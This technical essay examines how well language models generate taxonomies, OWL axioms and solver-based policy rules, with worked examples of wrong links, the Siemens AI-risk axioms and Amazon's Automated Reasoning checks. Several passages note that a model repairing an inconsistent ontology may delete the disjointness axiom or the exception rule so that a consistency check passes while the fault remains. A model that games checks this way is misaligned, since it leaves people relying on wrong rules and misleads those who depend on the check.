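Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, can matter more than size. Beliaeva and Rahmatullaev trained a small network to estimate, for every pair of classes, how likely one is to be a kind of the other. When a fixed language model with 4 billion parameters supplied the representations of class names, F1 was 0.06 on FoodOn and 0.44 on MatOnto. When they instead used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and fine-tuned it along with the network, F1 rose to 0.12 and 0.56. But this training requires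 correct links from the same ontology, which a company asking a model for its first taxonomy doesn't have.

A score also depends partly on how sure a system must be before it proposes a link. On the Plant Ontology, changing this cut-off raised the same trained model's F1 from 0.15 to 0.48. Recall rose from 0.09 to 0.39, while precision barely changed.

### One class under the wrong parent

Suppose a company's staff taxonomy is a tree with 41 classes and 40 links. `Employee` and `Contractor` are both kinds of `Worker`. `AgencyWorker` belongs under `Contractor` and has four subclasses, for drivers, cleaners, guards and clerks. Employees may read the staff directory, open shared files from home and take parental leave. Contractors may not see customer data, and their accounts close after 90 days.

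A language model puts `AgencyWorker` under `Employee` instead. The class and its four subclasses now inherit three permissions meant for others, which makes 5 × 3 = 15 wrong pairs of class and rule. They also escape two restrictions meant for them, which makes 5 × 2 = 10 more. In general, if n classes move together, gain a rules and lose b, the number of wrong pairs is

n(a + b),

which here is 25. The other 39 links are correct, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.975. If the model had misplaced only the drivers, the scores would be identical, but there would be five wrong pairs instead of 25.

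The reasoner reports no error. It takes "every agency worker is an employee" as true and correctly derives that agency drivers may take parental leave. An axiom stating that nobody is both an employee and a contractor would not help, because nothing in the ontology now connects agency workers with contractors. The reasoner would find a contradiction only if another statement, such as a personnel record, listed an agency worker as a contractor. Scanners for common design faults would probably find nothing either, because the tree is well formed.

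If the model had kept the correct link and added the wrong one, the same axiom would have exposed the mistake, because any agency worker would then violate it. The data-derived ontologies that Orzechowski and colleagues tested lack this protection because they contain no axioms that declare classes disjoint. In these ontologies, each record also counts under its own class and every class above it. If `AgencyWorker` were misplaced, five agency workers with an agency fee would be enough to reach the threshold for a permitted pattern, and agency fees would then be treated as normal for employees.

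Depending on the kind of rule, a wrong link can make a system *over-permissive*, so that it allows what it was meant to forbid, or *over-restrictive*, so that it blocks what should be allowed.

| Rule on the parent class | Effect of an invented link | Effect of a missing link |
|---|---|---|
| Permission, where the default is to refuse | Over-permissive | Over-restrictive |
| Prohibition, where the default is to allow | Over-restrictive | Over-permissive |

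Precision matters most for the safety of permissions, and recall for the safety of prohibitions. F1 combines the two, so it doesn't show which one is low. In the SWEET result, the 20 invented links per 100 true ones could extend permissions to classes that shouldn't have them, and the 60 missing links could leave classes outside prohibitions that should cover them.

The kind of error a model makes can also vary by subject. In the OntoLearner tests, Qwen3-8B accepted 159 false relations and missed only 4 true ones in a sample from the Gene Ontology. In a sample from a materials data science ontology, it accepted 6 false relations and missed 34 true ones. A company that tested its model on one subject could therefore prepare for the wrong kind of error in another.

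Missing links matter more in deep hierarchies. If a model finds each link with probability r, independently of the others, a rule for one class reaches a class d links below with probability r^d. With GPT-5.5's recall of 0.55 on MFOEM, a rule would reach a class three links down only 17% of the time, unless an extra link bypassed a missing one.

### Flat hierarchies

Models often add such a bridge by attaching a specific class directly to a very general one. Babaei Giglou and colleagues cite a study by Fathallah and colleagues, who generated ontologies in four subjects with GPT-4o, Mistral, Llama 4 and DeepSeek. All four models produced shallow hierarchies in which each class had a single parent. Cappelli and Di Marzo Serugendo guided ChatGPT-4o with a structured series of prompts and also got flat taxonomies, though these were logically consistent. These models are old, and newer ones may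 build deeper hierarchies.

Every link in a flat hierarchy can be true. For example, a model might put agency drivers directly under `Worker`, which is correct, but they then inherit only the rules about workers in general and none of the rules about contractors or agency staff. This mostly causes wrong refusals if the system refuses by default, but if it permits by default, the drivers keep their accounts after 90 days and can see customer data.

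Logical consistency is weak evidence that no links are missing, since a hierarchy with fewer links gives the reasoner fewer statements that could conflict. Allowing only one parent per class also loses rules. An agency guard is both an agency worker and a member of the security staff, so with a single parent, the rules for one of those groups would not apply to the guard. HyDRA's single-parent contract would cause this loss.

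### Objections to the gold standard

Some links that count as errors are reasonable. Babaei Giglou and colleagues note that experts could classify "cell death" as a biological process, a pathological state or a causal event. If the gold standard includes only one of these, the others count as invented. Exact matching also penalizes correct links that skip a level. If the reference links sedan to car and car to vehicle, a link from sedan to vehicle counts as an error, although it follows from the other two.

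Similarity scores also depend on how names are matched. Mishra and colleagues built ontologies from raw text, and the similarity between their graphs and the reference was 0.54 with exact name matching and 0.74 when names with similar meanings also counted. Neither figure is clearly the right one for a logic layer, where duplicate names do harm only until someone merges them.

The reference ontology may also contain far more than the task requires. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CQ4OE*, selected 35 questions for the Software Ontology, and answering them takes only 31 of its 1,971 classes. A generated ontology with just those 31 would answer every question and still miss over 98% of the reference classes. The researchers therefore built smaller gold standards for six ontologies, keeping an axiom only if some question becomes unanswerable without it. Even against these, nine language models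 recovered the terms named in the questions more reliably than they built the hierarchy, so oversized references do not fully explain the low scores.

Many test ontologies have been public for years, so a model may have read them in training, and memorisation would raise its scores. Babaei Giglou and colleagues looked for signs of this by measuring how predictable the relations in three ontologies were to the models. One, an ontology of units of measurement, was predictable enough to suggest that the models had seen it. Another, covering products and offers, was very unpredictable, yet the best model scored 0.83 on term typing there. Familiarity was not enough to produce a good hierarchy, since the best taxonomy score for units of measurement was only 0.23.

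*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) takes the stronger view that a model can produce a good ontology only to the extent that people have already documented the field. It cites an experiment in which models could not organise well-structured gibberish. That evidence is suggestive, but the names of a company's classes usually carry some meaning. Lippolis and colleagues, whose work the scale study reviews, also found that two reasoning models performed about equally well across six ontology projects.

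A cleaner test would use taxonomies that the model cannot have read. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) comes closer by comparing model-made taxonomies with ones software researchers published between January 2024 and October 2025, though models trained after those dates could still have seen them. The organisers of the LLMs4OL competition (2026) had a different concern about scores. Public leaderboards had encouraged teams to chase small gains, so they simplified the submission process.

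### From a score to wrong decisions

These objections make a single F1 hard to interpret, but the lowest scores are still poor. Disagreement among experts could explain part of a score of 0.66, but it is unlikely to explain 0.12 on FoodOn or 0.11 on the Gene Ontology, where most of the reference links are missing from the output or most of the proposed links are absent from the reference. A company that generates a hierarchy of that size and uses it without correction should expect many wrong links. The published scores are a much weaker guide for a few dozen classes, because the model has far fewer wrong parents to choose from. However, the model cannot rely on memorisation if the taxonomy is private.

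An F1 score can't be converted into a probability of wrong approvals, because that probability depends on which rules apply to the misplaced classes and how often requests involve those classes. Suppose the company with 41 classes handles 10,000 requests, 3% of them from agency workers, and half of those depend on one of the five rules. Its taxonomy, with an F1 of 0.975, would cause 150 wrong decisions. A taxonomy with an F1 of 0.5 would cause none if all its errors were in classes to which no rule applies.

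The company can measure these errors directly. A program can list every class that each rule applies to, and someone who knows the staff can compare the list with what the rule was meant to cover. With 41 classes and five rules, there are 205 pairs to check, and 25 of them would be wrong.

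## Axioms: wrong definitions that a reasoner accepts

The "is a kind of" links in a taxonomy are one type of axiom. Others define what a relation implies about the things it connects, or which classes cannot overlap. One wrong axiom of these other types can put people in the wrong class even when the hierarchy is correct, and the reasoner usually reports no error.

### The main kinds of axiom in OWL

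These six are among the most common:

| Axiom | In logic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclass | A ⊑ B | Every member of A is a member of B | Every agency worker is a contractor |
| Equivalence | A ≡ B | A and B have the same members | The contractors are exactly the people who send invoices |
| Disjointness | A ⊑ ¬B | Nothing belongs to both A and B | No employee is a contractor |
| Subproperty | P ⊑ Q | If P connects two things, so does Q | Anyone's line manager is also a colleague |
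| Domain | ∃P.⊤ ⊑ A | Anything that has a P belongs to A | Anyone who manages something is an employee |
| Range | ⊤ ⊑ ∀P.A | Every value of P belongs to A | Anything that someone manages is a team |

In this notation, ⊑ means "is included in", ¬ means "not" and ⊤ means "everything". The expression ∃P.⊤ means the things that have at least one value for the relation P, and ∀P.A means the things whose values for P all belong to A.

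An equivalence axiom is two subclass axioms, one in each direction. If a handbook only says that contractors send invoices, the equivalence in the table adds the false converse that anyone who sends an invoice is a contractor. A reasoner will then classify an employee who once invoices the company for travel costs as a contractor.

Of the six axiom types, only disjointness can produce a contradiction. Subclass, equivalence, subproperty, domain and range axioms are all true in a world with a single object that belongs to every class and has every relation to itself. All recorded facts about classes and relations are also true in that world, because OWL lets several names refer to one object. These axioms and facts are therefore consistent, however wrong they are. A consistency check can fail only if the ontology also contains disjointness axioms or another source of conflict, such as a negated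 statement or a limit on numerical values.

### A wrong domain axiom

Suppose a handbook contains the sentence "Every employee has a contract." The correct axiom is Employee ⊑ ∃hasContract.⊤. A language model reverses the sentence and makes `Employee` the domain of `hasContract`:

∃hasContract.⊤ ⊑ Employee.

Dana drives for an agency. The company's records state that Dana is a contractor and that Dana has contract 17. The reasoner infers from the second fact and the domain axiom that Dana is an employee. If employees may take parental leave, it also infers that Dana may. The reasoner reports no error because, under the open-world assumption, the lack of a record listing Dana as an employee is not evidence that Dana isn't one.

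Dana is now both an employee and a contractor. An axiom that makes the two classes disjoint can expose the mistake, but only if the records also state that Dana is a contractor:

| Disjointness axiom | Dana's recorded type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | None | Employee, no error |
| Missing | Contractor | Employee and contractor, no error |
| Present | None | Employee, no error |
| Present | Contractor | Contradiction |

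The contradiction follows from four statements together: the domain axiom, the disjointness axiom, Dana's type and Dana's contract. It doesn't show which of them is wrong. Deleting any one of them makes the ontology consistent again, but only deleting the domain axiom corrects the mistake. If a model repairs the ontology by deleting the disjointness axiom, Dana stays eligible for leave and the check passes.

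A contradiction can also stay hidden until someone adds data. Suppose the ontology contains the correct axiom that every contractor has a contract. The wrong domain axiom then makes every contractor an employee, which the disjointness axiom forbids, so the class `Contractor` cannot have any members. The ontology is still consistent until someone records a contractor. Reasoners can list classes that cannot have members, so a developer should check that list as well as the consistency result.

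Even a sensible attempt to fix the axiom can make it worse. Because contractors also have contracts, a model might add `Contractor` as a second domain of `hasContract`. OWL joins multiple domain axioms with "and", so everyone with a contract would then belong to both classes. The correct version has one domain, the union of the two classes.

### What missing disjointness can hide

Many conflicts can go unnoticed in a real ontology, such as the one volunteers built for DBpedia, a knowledge graph that programs extract from Wikipedia. *Enriching Ontologies with Disjointness Axioms using Large Language Models* (2024) counted only 23 explicit disjointness axioms in that ontology, such as one stating that nothing is both a fish and a mammal.

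In *Serving DBpedia with DOLCE*, Paulheim and Gangemi (2015) checked about 15 million DBpedia statements with a reasoner. Using DBpedia's own ontology, the reasoner found conflicts in 97,749 of them (0.65%). They then connected that ontology to DOLCE-Zero, a small general ontology that separates broad classes such as physical objects and social objects, and the number of conflicting statements rose to 3,654,255 (24.36%). One example is the statement that Tim Berners-Lee received the award "Royal Society". The range axiom for `award` makes the Royal Society an award, which conflicts with its recorded type.

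Disjointness caused only part of the increase, because the reasoner could also draw inferences from DOLCE-Zero's other axioms. Most of the 3.65 million statements may be true. Paulheim and Gangemi cite an estimate that 2.8% of such statements are wrong. If that is about right, false statements can explain at most about one in nine of the conflicts, and the rest must come from wrong types or wrong axioms. Because these faults repeat, someone who inspects a few hundred groups of similar conflicts could correct millions of statements.

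Experts do not always agree on which classes are disjoint. The DOLCE ontology separates events from objects, for example, while UFO, another general ontology, does not. A company that adds disjointness axioms to catch errors therefore has to decide which distinctions to enforce.

### How well models identify axioms

Bakker, Di Scala and colleagues (2025), in *Ontology Learning with LLMs*, tested whether language models can supply axioms. They took nine published ontologies with 15 to 93 classes, on subjects including railways, music, pizza and time, and removed the axioms. Twelve models then received the names of the classes and relations and had to identify the axioms. The researchers asked for all kinds at once or for one kind at a time, and included no examples, one example or five. They counted an axiom as correct only if it was in the original ontology. These are the average scores:

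| Axiom | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclass | 0.359 | 0.399 | 0.326 |
| Subproperty | 0.106 | 0.109 | 0.102 |
| Disjointness | 0.095 | 0.114 | 0.082 |
| Domain | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.043 |
| Range | 0.030 | 0.050 | 0.021 |

Across all kinds of axiom, OpenAI's o1 had the highest F1, 0.197, followed by o4-mini with 0.190, and GPT-4o-mini had the lowest, 0.065. Different prompts and repeated runs changed the averages by less than 0.01. Scores varied more with the ontology's subject. On subclass axioms, the average F1 was 0.642 for FOAF, a well-known vocabulary for describing people, and 0.218 for the music ontology.

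Flaws in the test probably explain some of the low scores. The Music Ontology has 60 classes but only two disjointness axioms, so a model that correctly adds that no recording is a person is scored as less precise. One of the prompts also asked for pairs without specifying whether to put the class or the relation first, and a model that chose the other order may have lost credit for correct domain and range axioms. A relation's name also often doesn't show which classes it applies to, since `hasContract` could reasonably apply to employees, suppliers or customers.

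The models' recall on disjointness axioms was 0.082, meaning they left out more than nine in ten of those in the original ontologies. They also proposed many domain axioms that the experts had not written, with a precision of 0.034. This combination is bad for a logic layer because the missing disjointness axioms could have exposed the domain axioms that were wrong.

The twelve models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models probably score higher. But writing more disjointness axioms may not be enough to catch more errors, because the ones Claude Opus 5.5 added in the UniProt experiment flagged nothing that other checks had missed.

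### A risk questionnaire at Siemens

Most of these axioms relate two named classes or a class and a relation, but business rules usually need longer conditions. *Automating AI Risk Profiling with LLM-Engineered OWL Axioms and Reasoning* (Goyal, Kamath and Shyam Sunder, 2026) describes an attempt at Siemens to have a model write such rules as axioms.

Siemens assesses its AI projects with a questionnaire of 33 yes-or-no questions. Experts then apply 63 rules to the answers to decide which hazards are relevant. One rule flags a risk of hallucination (false output that sounds plausible) if a system contains an AI model and produces text, audio, images or video.

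Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, translated the rules in four steps:

1. It matched each question to terms from AIRO, a public ontology of AI risk, and GARM, a Siemens extension with 130 classes.
2. It wrote an axiom for each rule, with the GARM ontology and one finished axiom in the prompt.
3. A reasoner called HermiT loaded the axiom, checked the ontology for consistency and drew inferences about a test project.
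4. If the result was wrong, the model received the reasoner's output and tried again.

Human experts checked the matches in the first step, designed the test project and decided what to do if the model's results differed from the reasoner's.

The test project in the paper's examples is an invented chatbot for a personnel department. K stands for the condition of the hallucination rule and contains every AI system with a model and one of the four kinds of output. Claude tried three patterns for connecting K to the hazard.

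In its first pattern, Claude defined a class with the equivalence axiom HallucinationRiskProfile ≡ K. The pipeline also had to link the project to a particular hazard, and Claude gave that hazard the same name. HermiT rejected the result as inconsistent.

The second pattern was a subclass axiom:

K ⊑ HallucinationHazard.

The ontology was consistent, but because the chatbot met the condition, the reasoner classified it as a hazard. Every statement about hazards would then apply to the chatbot too. Goyal and colleagues call this subsumption pollution.

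The third pattern links the system to the hazard through a relation:

K ⊑ ∃hasRelevantHazard.{Hallucination}.

The braces denote the single individual named `Hallucination`. The reasoner now infers that the chatbot has a relevant hazard and does not change the chatbot's class. Goyal and colleagues tried all three patterns on four types of rule, and only the third pattern worked for all four.

The second pattern is another form of the wrong domain axiom. If an axiom had made AI systems and hazards disjoint, the reasoner would have reported a contradiction when it loaded the chatbot's record. Without that axiom, a person had to notice that the chatbot was classified as a hazard.

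### What revealed the five defects

Goyal and colleagues sort the model's errors into five types. Their abstract claims that four of them are detectable only by a formal reasoner, but their own table of detection methods doesn't support this:

| Defect | What happened | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Punning | A class and an individual shared a name | HermiT |
| Wrong identifier | An import used `garm#` where the ontology used `garm`, or the reverse | Import into an ontology editor |
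| Subsumption pollution | The AI system became a hazard | HermiT with a test project |
| Type too general | The record stated `Modality` where the rule needed `Text` or `Audio` | A rule that failed to apply |
| Files not separated | Rules and project data were in one file | Use in a graph database |

A consistency check found only the punning. Finding the pollution required knowing which classes the chatbot should belong to. The paper's introduction is more accurate than its abstract on this point, because it says that experts must design test profiles to find the pollution and the overly general types.

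The overly general type is the most dangerous of the five for a risk assessment, because a profile that omits a hazard by mistake looks the same as one for a project without that hazard. When Claude wrote a project's record from its documentation, it described the output as `Modality`, the general class for kinds of output. The rules refer to subclasses such as `Text` and `Audio`. A `Modality` may or may not be text, so the reasoner correctly inferred nothing, and the hazard was missing from the profile.

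If text, audio, images and video are the only kinds of modality, an axiom stating that could have prevented this for the hallucination rule. The reasoner could then infer the hazard even when the kind of modality wasn't specified. The axiom wouldn't help with a rule that concerns only text.

The other two defects had little to do with logic. The wrong identifier came from an inconsistency in the source ontology that the model copied, and the import failed without an error message. The single file worked on a local reasoner, which merges everything it loads. It caused problems only in graph databases, which draw inferences from a designated schema and expect project data to be separate.

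Goyal and colleagues also say that four of the five errors are invisible in the text of the file, so a model reviewing its own output would not catch them. They did not test this, and it seems doubtful for the pollution. The axiom there means that every AI system of a certain kind is a hallucination hazard, and a reviewer who understands subclass axioms could notice the error without a reasoner.

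### A shared name for a class and an individual

Goyal and colleagues may have misdiagnosed the one defect that the consistency check did find. They say that using one name for a class and an individual violates OWL 2 DL, the version of the language designed for reasoners like HermiT. The W3C standard permits this in OWL 2 DL, although it was not allowed in the earlier OWL DL.

Under the current rules, the reasoner treats the class and the individual as two separate things with the same name. Renaming one of them would not change any inference, so punning cannot by itself make an ontology inconsistent. Something else must have caused HermiT's rejection, perhaps another axiom in the ontology or the software that loaded it. Goyal and colleagues do not report which statements conflicted.

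HermiT does not reject every case of punning, and the cases it accepts can still cause errors without any warning. Suppose `Hallucination` is both a class of hazards and an individual hazard, and an axiom requires a human reviewer for every member of the class. The individual does not automatically belong to the class that shares its name, so the reasoner will not infer that it needs a reviewer.

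### The test on two profiles

Claude produced a first prototype in hours instead of weeks, but every axiom needed at least one correction. The final 50 axioms all followed the third pattern. Goyal and colleagues tested them on the invented chatbot, which they had designed to trigger as many rules as possible, and on a real voice assistant. The axioms flagged 42 hazards for the chatbot and 11 for the assistant.

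The abstract reports full recall and no false positives. In the results, however, the stated agreement with experts covers only 15 representative axioms, which makes 30 decisions across the two profiles. All 15 hazards applied to the chatbot and seven applied to the assistant, so a false positive was possible in only eight decisions. If n independent decisions are all correct, the true error rate could still be as high as

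1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95% confidence. That is 9.5% for 30 decisions and 31% for eight. The decisions were not independent either, since all the axioms share a pattern, and the chatbot was already in use when the researchers chose that pattern.

Eight of the 50 axioms did not apply to either profile, because neither project had features such as web scraping or the output of biometric data. The paper counts this as correct. But an axiom with a mistyped condition, which could never apply to any project, would have given the same result. The loop that produced the axioms may have tested some of these eight on other data, but the reported results cannot show whether they work.

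Goyal and colleagues conclude that every deployed axiom comes with a formal proof of consistency. But the axioms they print contain no negation, so they could not contradict each other even if each one named the wrong hazard. Any conflict would have to involve a restriction elsewhere in the two ontologies. The evidence for the axioms is the comparison with expected answers, which required experts who already knew which hazards applied.

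### Whole ontologies from a short description

The Siemens experts supplied the rules and most of the vocabulary. NeOn-GPT starts with only a description of 120 to 150 words, some keywords and a few examples. An early version worked well for wine, a subject probably in the model's training data, but *LLMs4Life* (2024) reports that it did worse in specialised fields.

In *Extended NeOn-GPT*, Fathallah, Das and colleagues used a later version to generate 16 ontologies, one for each combination of four models and four subjects. This is the study that found the flat hierarchies. Its models are old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but they still illustrate what a consistency check can miss.

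The system prompts the model for some axioms by type. One prompt contains a definition of symmetric relations and an instruction to add any that make sense. Other prompts do the same for reflexive relations, which connect everything to itself, and for three more types. In its wine ontology, GPT-4o marked 72 relations as symmetric and 72 as reflexive. The expert ontology has one symmetric relation and no reflexive ones. Fathallah and colleagues suspect that the model applied both labels in bulk.

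A wrong reflexive axiom is especially harmful when the relation also has a domain axiom. Suppose `producesWine` is reflexive and its domain is `Winery`. Every grape, region and bottle then produces itself, and is therefore a winery. GPT-4o's draft had 104 domain axioms for 107 relations and attributes, so most of its reflexive relations probably had a domain, and each of these would make everything in the ontology a member of that domain. Yet the reasoners found the draft consistent before any repair. A scanner for common design faults found five critical faults in it.

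The models also wrote many more domain axioms than the experts in two of the subjects. The expert wine ontology has 11, and the generated ones have between 82 and 132. The expert sewer network ontology has 7, and the generated ones have between 79 and 157. Fathallah and colleagues did not check whether these axioms were correct, but each extra one is another chance for a reasoner to put something in the wrong class without reporting an error.

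Seven of the 16 drafts were inconsistent. NeOn-GPT gives the model an explanation of each contradiction and prompts it to add, delete or replace statements, for up to 25 rounds. Afterwards all 16 were consistent and the scanner found no critical faults. Fathallah and colleagues caution that a model may remove a problematic element instead of correcting it. They also have the model repair only the critical faults that the scanner finds, because models often struggled with the others. The scanner ranks missing disjointness one level below critical, so the loop can finish without adding the disjointness axioms that would reveal further mistakes.

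The models fell furthest short of the experts in environmental microbiology. The expert ontology has 16,303 logical axioms, and the largest generated one has 494. This was also the only subject in which all four drafts were consistent from the start, which fits with how few axioms they contained.

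## Company rules translated into solver logic

Ontology axioms mostly describe kinds of things and how they relate. Company policies depend more on amounts, dates and conditions, so Amazon's service, Automated Reasoning checks, uses if-then rules over variables. The parental-leave rule is an example.

### How the service builds a policy model

An and colleagues describe four steps:

1. A program splits the policy document into spans of text.
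2. A language model picks out the statements in each span that it can formalize, and writes types, variables and rules for them. If the result contains an error such as bad syntax, the model receives the error and tries again.
3. A program compares the variables from all spans by text similarity and merges those that are close enough. It renames variables that share a name but don't seem to mean the same thing.
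4. The program pools all the rules and drops only exact duplicates.

A checking tool then warns of unused variables, contradictory rules and groups of rules that have nothing in common. Human review is optional. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) also announced automated ways to improve a policy after it is created.

Splitting a policy document helps because language models lose accuracy when a prompt is long and mostly irrelevant, and these documents can be very long. One 274-page document became 1,467 rules. But a model given only page 2 to translate can't account for an exception on page 30.

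Combining the rules cannot reconnect an exception to the rule it limits. The service joins the rules with "and", and in ordinary logic a new statement never removes a conclusion that earlier statements support. Suppose a handbook's summary page says that staff can take parental leave after a year, and a later chapter limits this to full-time staff. If the model turns each passage into a rule that grants leave, the looser rule makes a part-time employee eligible after a year, and the stricter one has no effect. The two rules don't contradict each other, so the checking tool reports no conflict.

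### How the service checks an answer

Three language models each translate the question and answer into premises P and a claim C. The service then gives each pair a confidence score, which is the share of the k translations T that support it:

confidence(P, C) = |{T : T ⊨ (P ⇒ C) and T ⊭ ¬P}| / k.

The first condition requires T to imply that C follows from P. The second excludes any translation that rules P out, because such a translation would meet the first condition trivially. Suppose a full-time employee mentions her start date, and two models calculate 18 months of employment while the third calculates 6. The pair with 18 months has a confidence of 2/3. By default the service requires 3/3, so it returns TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS.

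A solver makes this comparison on the formulas themselves. LINC, an earlier academic system, instead has one model translate the same text several times and takes a majority vote on the verdicts. However, different translations can produce the same verdict. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example in which reversing > to < in a formula leaves the verdict unchanged.

These are all the possible verdicts, in the order in which the service considers them:

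| Verdict | Condition | Response that AWS recommends |
|---|---|---|
| TOO_COMPLEX | The text or its translation is too long | Shorten the input or split the policy |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | Too few translations agree | Ask the user, or describe the variables better |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | The schema has no variables for the text | Add variables, or filter out unrelated questions |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict the rules | Check the input, then the rules |
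| INVALID | The claim contradicts the rules and premises | Block or rewrite the answer |
| VALID | The claim follows from the rules and premises | Send the answer |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim could be true or false | Add the missing conditions, or ask for them |

An and colleagues illustrate the last verdict with a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit, and a chatbot answers no. With her 40% discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, she would pay $35.75, 35 cents too much. But visitors may cover up to half the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value. Using credits cuts her discount to 25% and raises the fee to $38.125 before tax. She can cover $15 of that with credits that cost $9 and pay the other $23.125 in cash. With tax, the total is $35.34, so she can afford to visit.

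Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's "no" correct. The solver returned SATISFIABLE, with one scenario in which she buys credits and one in which she doesn't.

That verdict blocks the wrong answer, but it would also block the right one. "Can I visit?" means "Is there any way of paying that works?", while a claim is VALID only if it holds in every scenario, including those where she buys no credits. A plain "yes" would therefore be SATISFIABLE too, and the chatbot would have to mention the credits to have a chance of approval. The service's rules cannot use "there is" or "for all", a limit An and colleagues justify by saying that policy documents rarely need complicated uses of them.

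### An exception that contradicts its rule

The refund policy of an airline, Ryanair, states early on that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. It later lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to let board. The service turned the two passages into separate rules:

`(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel)) (not isRefundEligible))`

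`(=> (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING) isRefundEligible)`

A passenger writes that her flight left without her because the airline denied her boarding, and the chatbot correctly tells her that she is eligible for a refund. The first rule makes her ineligible and the second makes her eligible, so no assignment of values satisfies both rules together with her premises.

Because the rules and premises are inconsistent, together they entail both "eligible" and "not eligible". A checker that tested only for entailment would return VALID whichever answer the chatbot gave. The service tests for IMPOSSIBLE first, so it approves neither answer. Testing for INVALID before VALID would also prevent the false approval, but the company would then look for the fault in the chatbot's answer when it is in the rules.

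The test for IMPOSSIBLE helps only if the premises mention the exception. If the passenger writes only that the flight left without her, the general rule applies without any conflict. The solver even infers that the airline didn't deny her boarding, because otherwise the two rules could not both hold. A chatbot that tells her she gets no refund is then approved without asking why she didn't travel. Adding "and the reason was not denied boarding" to the general rule's conditions corrects all three cases:

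| Passenger's account | Chatbot's answer | Verdict with the generated rules | Verdict after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not travel, denied boarding | Refund | IMPOSSIBLE | VALID |
| Did not travel, denied boarding | No refund | IMPOSSIBLE | INVALID |
| Did not travel, no reason given | No refund | VALID | SATISFIABLE |

AWS suggests that customers ask its command-line assistant for a fix, such as deleting one of the conflicting rules or merging them. Deleting the exception would remove the conflict but make things worse, because the service would then approve "no refund" for passengers who were denied boarding. The same thing happens if the model overlooks the exception from the start, so a contradiction is better than a missing exception.

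If the rules contradict each other whatever the premises are, the service returns IMPOSSIBLE for every request, and the company will notice quickly. But the refund conflict appears only when someone mentions being denied boarding.

An and colleagues had a language model revise rejected answers for up to five rounds, using the service's feedback. After revision, 83% of the INVALID answers and 69% of the SATISFIABLE ones became VALID, but none of the IMPOSSIBLE ones did.

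### A conclusion without its condition

A model can also record a conclusion but leave out its condition. For example, the rule `eligibleForParentalLeave`, written with no condition, makes even a new part-time hire eligible. AWS calls a rule with no "if" part a bare assertion and recommends it only for limits that always hold, such as a balance that cannot be negative.

If the chatbot correctly tells this employee that she can't take leave, the verdict is INVALID, or IMPOSSIBLE if the translation treats "not eligible" as a premise. An application that rewrites rejected answers would then push the chatbot towards the wrong answer.

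The service warns when a translation contains a statement that is always true or always false. But AWS limits this warning to problems that exist independently of the policy's rules, and here the translation is correct. The evidence is one rule with no conditions, which a reader would find in the list of rules that support the verdict.

### The main experiment

An and colleagues tested the service on questions about 59 policy documents from ConditionalQA, a public benchmark in which many answers hold only under stated conditions. The test set had 377 correct answers and 186 cases that the service should not approve. Of those 186, 14 were questions that the documents don't answer, and the rest were correct answers altered to be wrong, for example by removing a necessary condition or changing yes to no. The researchers ran each of the 563 cases three times, for 1,689 decisions. Language models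 generated the policy models, which nobody corrected.

| | Approved | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should be approved | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Should not be approved | 10 | 548 | 558 |
| Total | 179 | 1,510 | 1,689 |

The main scores follow from these counts:

soundness = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

recall = 169/1,131 = 14.9%

precision = 169/179 = 94.4%

So 5.6% of the VALID verdicts were wrong, and the service failed to approve 85% of the correct answers. The 99.4% is also less certain than it would be with 1,689 separate questions, because each case ran three times. The ten wrong approvals could come from as few as four cases.

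AWS had announced the service's general release in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). In this experiment, accuracy in the usual sense (the share of correct decisions) was 42.4%.

### What the soundness score rewards

Soundness, as An and colleagues define it, is high for any checker that rarely approves anything. A checker that approves nothing scores 100%, and one that approves everything would still score 67% here, because only a third of the cases should be refused. One that approves 3% of answers at random would wrongly approve about 1% of cases (0.03 × 0.33), so it would score 99.0% and meet the 99% target. The service did much better than chance, since approving 179 answers at random would have let through about 59 wrong ones instead of 10.

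An and colleagues chose this metric over precision after hearing from customers, whose chatbots handle thousands of requests a day. These customers want to know how likely a request is to end in a wrong approval, whereas precision measures how often the service's approvals are correct. They acknowledge that a service can improve its score on their metric by abstaining, so they also report recall.

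Their reasoning makes sense for a company that wants to estimate total harm. If its requests resemble those in the benchmark, it should expect about 59 wrong approvals per 10,000 requests. But an employee who receives an approved answer, or an auditor who samples the approvals, needs the 5.6% figure.

Both numbers depend on how often the chatbot is wrong. The service approved 1.8% of the cases that it should have refused, so if q is the share of such cases,

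soundness = 1 − 0.018q.

In the benchmark, q is 0.33. If a chatbot were wrong 5% of the time (q = 0.05) and the service still approved 1.8% of wrong answers and 14.9% of correct ones, soundness would rise to 99.9% and about 0.6% of approvals would be wrong. These figures may be optimistic, because An and colleagues caution that their altered answers may not resemble the mistakes language models really make, and subtler mistakes could pass more often.

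They also compared the service with language models acting as judges and with other checkers:

| Method | Soundness | Recall | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 10 of 179 (5.6%) |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 27 of 344 (7.8%) |
| Three model judgments agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 30 of 396 (7.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking | 97.1% | 55.0% | 49 of 671 (7.3%) |
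| LINC | 99.9% | 6.6% | 1 of 76 (1.3%) |

Only LINC and Amazon's service with agreement reached the 99% target. LINC was the sounder of the two, but it could not formalize 696 of the 1,689 cases. These failures count as refusals in the experiment, which helps LINC's soundness because a refusal can't approve a wrong answer.

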